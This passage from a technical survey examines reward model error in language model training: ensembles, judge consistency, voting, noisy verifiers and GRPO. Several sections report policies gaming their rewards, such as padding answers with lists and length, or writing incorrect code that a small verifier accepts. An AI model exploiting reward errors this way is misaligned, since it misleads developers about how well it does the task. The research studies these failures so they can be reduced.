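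Shared error includes biases that most annotators have in common. It also includes the effect of careless labeling mistakes if every model learns from the same labels.

### Averaging correlated estimates

Reward models are rarely independent, because developers usually build them from the same pretrained language model. Suppose the deviations of any two models have a correlation of $c$. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. With $k$ models there are $k$ variances of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $cs^2$, and taking the average divides the total by $k^2$:

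$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} e_m\Big)=\frac{k s^2+k(k-1)c s^2}{k^2}=s^2\Big(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\Big)$$

With a correlation of $c=0.5$, averaging $k=5$ models gives a variance of $s^2(0.5+0.1)=0.6s^2$, compared with $0.2s^2$ if the models were independent. At the same correlation, the variance would stay above $0.5s^2$ no matter how many models were averaged.

Correlation also makes the remaining error harder to detect. The variance measured among the models is on average only $(1-c)s^2$, or $0.5s^2$ in this example. A developer who assumed the five models were independent would divide this by five and conclude that their average has a variance of $0.1s^2$, a sixth of the true value.

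### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the variation in reward estimates comes from pretraining and how much from the later training on preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each model on preferences five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks included comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

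The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained model and 40% if they came from different ones. Agreement by chance would be about 6%.

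Two models with similar accuracy can disagree this much because they can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so it tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, its score for the winner was 2.21 points above its average score for a summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with reward models built from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original 2.21, when measured with reward models built from different ones.

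The reward models' rankings of a policy's new summaries became less similar as the policy learned from one of the models, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. In the earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, the two reward models learned from separate halves of the data but had the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the shared pretraining may have made the gap between their scores too small.

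### Reward model size and estimate variance

Larger reward models should agree more often on the best response if their estimates have lower variance. For each model size, the table shows the average percent accuracy and the percentage of the time that two models of that size chose the same response out of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Agreement, same pretraining | Agreement, different pretraining |
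|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Assistant conversations | 220 million | 66.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Assistant conversations | 770 million | 68.5 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Assistant conversations | 3 billion | 69.2 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Larger reward models were more accurate, but they did not consistently agree with each other more. Agreement between models with the same pretraining fell with size on both summaries and conversations. Agreement between models with different pretraining fell with size on summaries but rose by three points on conversations.

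Agreement on the best response measures estimate variance only indirectly, because it also depends on how close the top responses are in quality. But larger models also showed no clear advantage in the share of the apparent gain that remained when differently pretrained models scored the same responses. From the smallest models to the largest, this share was 80%, 74% and 76% for the best of 64 summaries, and 78%, 79% and 81% for the best of 32 assistant responses.

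This evidence is thin because it covers only one family of models at three sizes, none above 3 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with a current model would mean pretraining it several times, which is very expensive. There is good evidence that larger reward models are more accurate on average, but not that two large models trained the same way agree more than two small ones.

### What ensembles fix

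An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Bradley-Terry rewards include an arbitrary constant, so each model can have a different zero point, and a median or minimum across models then means little. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that kept the two rewards in each pair centred near zero.

They then built ensembles of five models that differed in the seed for either preference training or pretraining. The table shows the percentage of the time that the response with the highest average score beat one from the starting policy. The winner was the response that a larger T5 reward model scored higher.

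| Parameters per model | Summaries: one model | Five preference-training seeds | Five pretraining seeds | Conversations: one model | Five preference-training seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The best of 64 summaries and the best of 32 assistant responses both improved more when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining seeds, as the formula for correlated estimates predicts. Five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on conversations. The larger T5 model that judged the outputs had learned from the same preferences and might share some of the ensemble's errors, but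 a PaLM 2 model that had not seen those preferences also favored the ensembles over single reward models.

Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning too, but they didn't prevent overoptimization. When a policy was trained to write summaries using rewards from the smallest models, weakening the KL penalty lowered its score from the larger T5 model. Averaging the rewards from five models with different pretraining seeds made the drop smaller.

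Averaging the ensemble's scores could not correct some errors because every member rewarded them. Policies trained for helpfulness began writing about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

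Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give different scores to responses near the boundary between good and bad, but similar scores to responses unlike any in their training data. A policy can therefore shift toward responses that all the models score wrongly in the same way.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used comparisons of Reddit summaries to test whether reward models disagree most where they are most likely to be wrong. If they did, developers could collect more labels for the responses that models disagree on, or stop the policy from relying on the scores of those responses. The reward models all started from the same pretrained model, but each had a different random initialization of the final layer and was trained on a different random half of the data.

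In the first experiment, the researchers used disagreement to choose which 4,096 pairs to learn from. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

In the second experiment, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions, so they could measure how far each ensemble was from the correct probability. The rank correlation between disagreement within an ensemble and its error was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42. The larger figure corresponds to only about 13% of the variation in error. The correlation was slightly higher for larger models, so their disagreement was a better guide to their errors, but this doesn't show that their estimates varied less.

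The ensembles' predicted probabilities were well calibrated on average, but a prediction of 50% can still mean either that people are evenly divided or that the model can't predict which summary they prefer. More labels on similar pairs would help much only in the second case.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model. The later results with different pretraining seeds support this explanation, although those ensembles still shared errors.

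Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used disagreement to control how far a policy could move. Their objective is

$$\bar r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the ensemble's average reward and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its members' scores. This multiplies the usual KL penalty by the disagreement about each response. Doubling a response's probability costs 0.69 reward points if the variance is 1 and 2.77 if it is 4.

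The ensemble consisted of ten scalar heads on a single Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model on preferences with one head, froze it, and then trained the ten heads together. On the four parts of RewardBench, the median variance of the ten scores for a good response was above 3. The gap between the scores for good and bad responses also varied between heads, so the heads differed by more than an added constant. Some of the variation may have come from the heads' random starting weights, because training was short and used a low learning rate. Comparing the heads also can't reveal errors in the network they share.

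Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the variance-weighted one. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 5% with the weighted penalty. The average scores were 0.31 and 0.34, a difference that was not statistically significant.

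The new method therefore made bad results rarer without lowering the average. But its penalty was probably much stronger overall than the ordinary one, which had a weight of 1, because the typical variance on RewardBench was above 3. The experiment did not include an ordinary penalty of the same average strength, which might also have made bad results rarer. The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that estimates are centred on the true reward, so it does not cover shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues saw little benefit from a simpler penalty. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score raised the win rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1% for the smallest models, but lowered it from 90.0% to 89.5% for the largest.

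### How often judges repeat their verdicts

Generative reward models add sampling noise. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three language models as judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one test, the judges decided whether summaries were consistent with the original articles. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The other columns show accuracy in percent, averaged with equal weight on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

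| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

With sampling turned off, the judge outputs its most probable token at every step, so every run is identical. This did not improve accuracy, because the judge repeated the same mistakes in every run. A majority vote raised accuracy by one to three points.

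The judges were less consistent when they compared two chatbot conversations and could choose either one or a tie. Alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of cases. Alpha between different people on this test was 0.48. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that newer and larger models were more consistent, but the least consistent judge was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models also differ in age and training, so this comparison can't show whether size reduces sampling noise.

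A judge model can score consistently but inaccurately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. But Llama's scores correlated less with human ratings. On mathematics, its correlation was 0.03, while Qwen's was 0.51. Llama had less sampling noise but more error that repeated scoring would not reveal.

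Sampling noise also makes it hard to tell from a single run how well different judges agree. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), three judges each evaluated the same answers 100 times with little randomness, and their agreement rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the run.

### What majority votes can correct

Suppose a judge has a probability $p$ of giving the right verdict on a pair, independently on each run. A majority of five is right if at least three verdicts are right:

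$$P_5(p)=10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

For $p=0.7$, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. For $p=0.3$, it is right only 16% of the time. Voting makes the judge's most likely verdict more certain, whether or not it is correct.

A judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how much voting will help. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time on two thirds of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, where the worse response is more fluent, for an average of 70%. Five votes would raise its accuracy to 99% on the first group but lower it to 16% on the second, for an average of 72%. With very many votes, the average would fall to 67%, because the judge would be right on every pair in the first group and wrong on every pair in the second.

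The results for DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that writes principles and critiques before scoring, also suggest that many errors persist across samples. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses before each run and added up the scores. The judge's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 67.9% with one sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. If each sample had an independent 67.9% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote of five would have reached 81%. This calculation is only a rough guide because some of the benchmarks' questions have more than two responses.

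The gain from using 32 samples also depends on the baseline. It was 3.1 points over a single sample, but only 1.1 points over the 69.9% that DeepSeek-GRM scored with sampling turned off.

A model that writes a critique and then applies a scalar head gained only 0.3 points from averaging eight samples. Its critiques changed from run to run, but its scores hardly did. Averaging only removes variation between samples, so a small gain may mean that a reward model's scores are consistent, whether or not they are accurate.

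Filtering judgements helped more than collecting extra ones. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model to predict whether a critique had led to the right verdict, then kept the highest-scoring half of the judgements. This raised the average to 72.0% with eight samples, which was better than 32 samples without filtering, and to 72.8% with 32. Unlike a plain vote, a filter can in principle favor a correct minority.

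Repeated sampling can also substitute for size. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter judge. But the larger model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so 32 runs of the smaller model probably require more computation than one run of the larger.

### Verdict probabilities instead of samples

An answer-only judge does not need repeated sampling, because its exact probability for each verdict can be read after one pass. If it gives response B a probability of 0.6, sampling $k$ verdicts would only estimate that 0.6, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/k}$. The error is 0.22 with five samples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,400.

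*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether using these probabilities makes judges more accurate. For four language models, it compared the judge's single most probable score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

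Most of this gain came from breaking ties. The Llama model's most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The weighted averages chose correctly on 69% of those pairs, which accounts for $35\times(0.69-0.50)=6.7$ of the 7.1 points.

Probabilities also help with position bias. In one test, the Llama model compared each pair in both orders and could call a tie. Combining its most probable verdicts from the two orders gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts conflicted, the probabilities still showed which preference was stronger.

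Reading a judge's output probabilities works less well after it has reasoned because, as in *Constitutional AI*, the reasoning usually determines the verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o only had to name the better response, the figures were 0.065 and 0.002. A developer still has to sample the judge's reasoning repeatedly to find out how often it would choose response A.

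When Wang and colleagues used weighted averages for scoring, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The judges that reasoned wrote one brief explanation with sampling turned off, so the experiment did not test averaging over many explanations. The three smaller models did better with reasoning when they had to name the better response directly. Combining repeated sampling with token probabilities may help a little. Liu and colleagues found that weighting eight votes by their token probabilities raised the average accuracy of an ordinary language model judge from 67.6% to 68.1%.

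*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a wide spread of probability over possible ratings as a sign that the reward model is uncertain, and a narrow spread as a sign of confidence. This spread comes from a single trained model, so it does not measure how much reward estimates vary between models. A second model trained with another seed could be just as confident in a different rating.

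## What random reward errors do to reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning run scores many thousands of responses, so errors in random directions might average out even without ensembles or repeated votes. Some researchers conclude that random errors only slow training down, while others have measured lasting damage. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of random error.

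### Why random errors can cancel

Suppose the policy receives the reward $r+\epsilon$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\epsilon$ is an error. The argument that such errors do little harm has three premises: the errors average zero, every score gets a newly drawn error, and the error does not depend on the response. A policy gradient update multiplies the reward by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the direction that makes the response more likely. The expected update is therefore

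$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\epsilon)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}[\epsilon]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

We can write the error term as a product of two averages only because the error does not depend on the response. If $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon]=0$, the term is zero and the expected update is the same as with perfect rewards. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policies that get a reward at every step, a setting that includes one reward per response.

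The errors can have a nonzero average without biasing training, as long as that average is the same for every response. Raising every reward equally has no effect on average, just as subtracting a baseline has none, but an error that tends to be larger for some responses than for others does bias training. It also matters that the error is drawn afresh each time the policy writes a response, because the errors cancel over many updates. If a response got the same error every time, further training would repeat the error.

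Noise makes each update less precise. If the errors have variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ and an update averages over $K$ responses, the noise adds at most $\sigma_\epsilon^2W^2/K$ to the variance of the update, where $W^2$ is the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Quadrupling the number of responses cuts the added variance to a quarter.

### A few accurate rewards or many noisy ones

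A developer with a fixed labeling budget can therefore buy a few accurate rewards or many noisy ones. Suppose labeling one response costs $c$ and the label has error variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2(c)$. A budget of $B$ pays for $K=B/c$ responses, so the added variance is proportional to $c\,\sigma_\epsilon^2(c)$. Timor and colleagues show that the best price per label minimizes this product.

| How the error variance changes with the price $c$ | Best purchase |
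|---|---|
| Falls faster than $1/c$ | The most accurate labels |
| Falls as $1/c$ | Any price gives the same result |
| Falls more slowly than $1/c$ | The cheapest labels |
| Falls in a straight line to zero at some price | Either the cheapest or the perfect labels, nothing in between |
| Falls as $1/c$ toward a floor above zero | The cheapest labels |

An expert who costs ten times as much as a crowdworker is worth the price only if the expert's error variance is less than a tenth of the crowdworker's. Averaging independent annotators is the second case in the table, since two annotators cost twice as much and halve the variance. The calculation leaves out the cost of generating the extra responses, and including it would favor accurate labels. It also assumes that cheap labels are noisy but not biased.

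### Right-or-wrong rewards

Most experiments on noisy rewards use tasks with right and wrong answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A verifier can reject right answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives).

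Such errors always depend on the response, because a right answer can only lose reward and a wrong one can only gain it. But if the error rates are the same for all right answers and for all wrong ones, the effect is simple. A right answer passes with a probability equal to the true-positive rate (TPR), and a wrong answer passes with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). If the true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected noisy reward $\tilde r$ is

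$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,r^*=\text{FPR}+J\,r^*$$

Youden's index $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J=0.5$.

If the policy is right with probability $a$, its average noisy reward is $\text{FPR}+Ja$. Subtracting this baseline leaves an expected advantage of $J(r^*-a)$, which is $J$ times the advantage with perfect rewards. When both kinds of error have the same rate $e$, $J$ equals $1-2e$. Random flips in preference labels shrink the better response's lead by the same factor.

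### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a model of training with GRPO. In its simplest form, the probability $w$ of a wrong answer to a prompt changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers therefore become rarer until they disappear, however small $J$ is. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, and that training with $J=0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards.

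They tested the model by training Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The policy solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
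| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the model predicts. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was surprisingly fast for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the true value of $J$ was even lower because responses over the length limit automatically scored zero.

The experiment can't show whether noise changes the final result, because every run stopped after the same number of steps, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about it. They also trained without a KL penalty, which would pull the policy back toward its starting point. Noise weakens the push from the reward but not the pull from the penalty, so with a penalty the two balance at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with a penalty of fixed strength, noisy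 rewards make the final accuracy strictly lower, however long training continues.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, and varied the number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted, and additional responses helped less and less. This is evidence that computation does not substitute for an accurate verifier, but adding responses per prompt is different from adding training steps, which are needed under the model by Rad and colleagues.

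### Group normalization with noisy rewards

Noise affects both the advantage and the standard deviation $\sigma$ that GRPO divides it by. In a large group, the expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. The table compares this gap for perfect rewards and for a verifier that has a 25% rate of each kind of error, so $J=0.5$.

| Share of responses that are right | Gap with perfect rewards | Gap with noisy rewards | Noisy gap as a share of the perfect one |
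|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.09 | 33% |
| 2% | 7.14 | 1.14 | 16% |

A right answer to a hard prompt gets a very large advantage when rewards are perfect, because few other answers are rewarded. Noisy rewards shrink that advantage by also rewarding some wrong answers. At $J=0.5$, training therefore needs twice as many steps as with perfect rewards on prompts of medium difficulty, but about six times as many on a prompt that the policy initially solves 2% of the time.

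Normalization may also explain why the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. In the Python experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at $J=0.3$. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 0.68 with only false positives and 1.56 with only false negatives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, the size used in that experiment, where the values are 0.60 and 0.75. When the policy is usually right, $J/\sigma$ is instead lower with only false negatives. False negatives did more harm in the GSM8K experiment, perhaps because its problems were easier for the policy.

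In small groups, normalization can also turn reward errors into large updates. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, perfect rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the verifier flips each result with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer passes. If exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. These updates cancel on average, since each of the eight is equally likely to be the one that passes, but they make training less stable.

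Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared flipping the results of individual responses with flipping those of the whole group. Both change the expected reward equally, but a whole-group flip exactly reverses every advantage and has no effect when all the responses have the same reward. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on basic Python problems, drawing new flips each time a prompt came up. With a flip rate of 10%, the final score on held-out problems was 88.3% for whole-group flips and 86.3% for individual flips, compared with 88.4% without noise. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the loss from whole-group flips was less than one point at rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

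Real verifiers' errors also tend to affect a whole group together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight responses to the same mathematics problem. Eight scores with this correlation average out errors only about as well as $8/(1+7\times0.53)=1.7$ independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect the problem's difficulty, since a verifier cannot wrongly reject right answers if there are none. But if a verifier rejects every right answer because of how the policy writes fractions, all eight responses get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

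### Wrong answers fixed to a prompt

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors in the answer key instead of random flips. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the key for some or all of them. Earlier researchers had used this dataset as an example of completely wrong labels and found that training still worked well. Zhu and Kang checked it with GPT-5 Pro, manual review and an equivalence-checking program, and removed 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right.

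On the cleaned dataset, accuracy fell at every noise level tested. Across the benchmarks, it fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. On AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, the drop reached 11.4 points. Training on only wrong keys did no better than rewarding the policy just for putting its answer in the required box.

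The formula for $J$ shows how a fixed wrong answer in the key differs from a random flip. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If verdicts flip at random with a probability of 10%, $J$ is 0.8 on every problem. If the key instead contains that particular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so $J=0-0.5=-0.5$. The average $J$ over all problems may still be positive, but every update on this problem pushes the policy toward the same mistake. Zhu and Kang's policy got 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

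A wrong label does less harm if the policy never produces it as an answer. Every response then gets zero reward, and the only loss is a wasted prompt. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the policy can reproduce from those it can't.

The kind of error explains much of the conflict but not all of it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the policy's most frequent wrong answer. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, results stayed close to those with clean labels when up to 30% of the answers were replaced. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. At low noise levels the two papers may disagree mainly in wording, since a loss of 1.5 points could also count as "close."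 The 70% figure is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's steady decline. Some of the replacement answers may have been right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, and the two papers also used different models and training sets.

Errors that stay fixed to a prompt can also do little harm when they don't favor a particular wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Reversal rewards all wrong answers equally, so it doesn't teach the policy any one of them. But a Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

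Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some good results under noise may not come from the rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but helped other model families little or made them worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%.

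Fixed errors that occur naturally in a dataset also do harm, as artificial ones do. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

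If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the noise from the average reward:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30%, $J$ is 0.5, so the reward for a pass becomes 1.6 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.4. A right answer then has an expected reward of $0.7\times1.6-0.3\times0.4=1$, and a wrong answer has an expected reward of $0.2\times1.6-0.8\times0.4=0$.

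This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. The table shows accuracy in percent for the version without division, with random flips at known rates. MATH is a set of competition problems.

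| Policy and task | FPR and FNR | Perfect rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, GSM8K | 20% and 30% | 74.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, GSM8K | 40% and 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, GSM8K | 20% and 30% | 65.7 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, MATH | 30% and 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, MATH | 30% and 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

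The correction helped in every row, but when the error rates are the same for every prompt, it only divides every advantage by $J$. This scaling is not specific to noise, and a developer could get the same effect by giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. It might explain why the smallest Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as regularization.

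The uncorrected losses may also be larger than in ordinary training. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the method with real reward models, converting their scores to pass or fail. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training problems, using correct solutions and deliberately corrupted ones. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. With this reward model, the correction raised the small Llama policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. Gains on programming problems were 1.5 points or less.

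A second method, from Cai and colleagues, needs only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the verifier's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that the method added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

Zhu and Kang tested this method on data in which half the answer keys were wrong, and gave it the true error rates. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other algorithms that might have reduced the effect of noise. All five scored between 3.1 and 7.3 points below training on clean data. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked. The correction can't undo the training toward wrong answers on prompts with wrong keys, because an average error rate doesn't identify those prompts.

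### Which premises fail for a learned reward model

Most of these experiments used mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer and researchers can add errors of a chosen kind. A reward model trained on human preferences makes a different kind of error. A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its error on that response is also the same every time. The error also depends on the response, since the model calculates the score from the text. Even if its errors average zero over the training data, they may not average zero over the responses the policy writes later. Only the sampling noise of a generative reward model is random each time a response is scored.

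Timor and colleagues calculate the effect of such errors. If the reward model overrates response $y$ to prompt $x$ by $b(x,y)$, the expected update is the correct one plus the gradient of the policy's average $b$. The expected squared error of an update based on $K$ responses is

$$\frac{V}{K}+\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[b(x,y)]\big\|^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of an update based on one response. More responses shrink only the first term. For example, if a reward model overrates fluent answers by one point, a policy can gain 0.4 points by raising its share of fluent answers from 50% to 90%, even if the answers get no better.

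Some fixed errors can still cancel out. A policy rarely writes exactly the same response twice, so errors that vary haphazardly between responses would act much like fresh noise. But reward models learn from features that many responses share, so similar responses tend to get similar errors.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the verifier, the policy's best score on held-out problems was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when the tests were actually run. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the best score was 70.4%, reached early in training. The policy's score then fell to 65.2% while the small verifier's rewards kept rising. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the two may have differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number. But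 the small verifier lowered the score far more than reversing 30% of the groups at random did, presumably because the policy learned to write the kind of incorrect code that the verifier accepted.

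## Why accuracy alone does not make a reward useful for training

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Policy gradient methods depend on how much rewards differ, which ranking accuracy does not measure. Differences between responses the policy is likely to write matter most.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

Reward variance measures those differences. For a prompt $x$, it is

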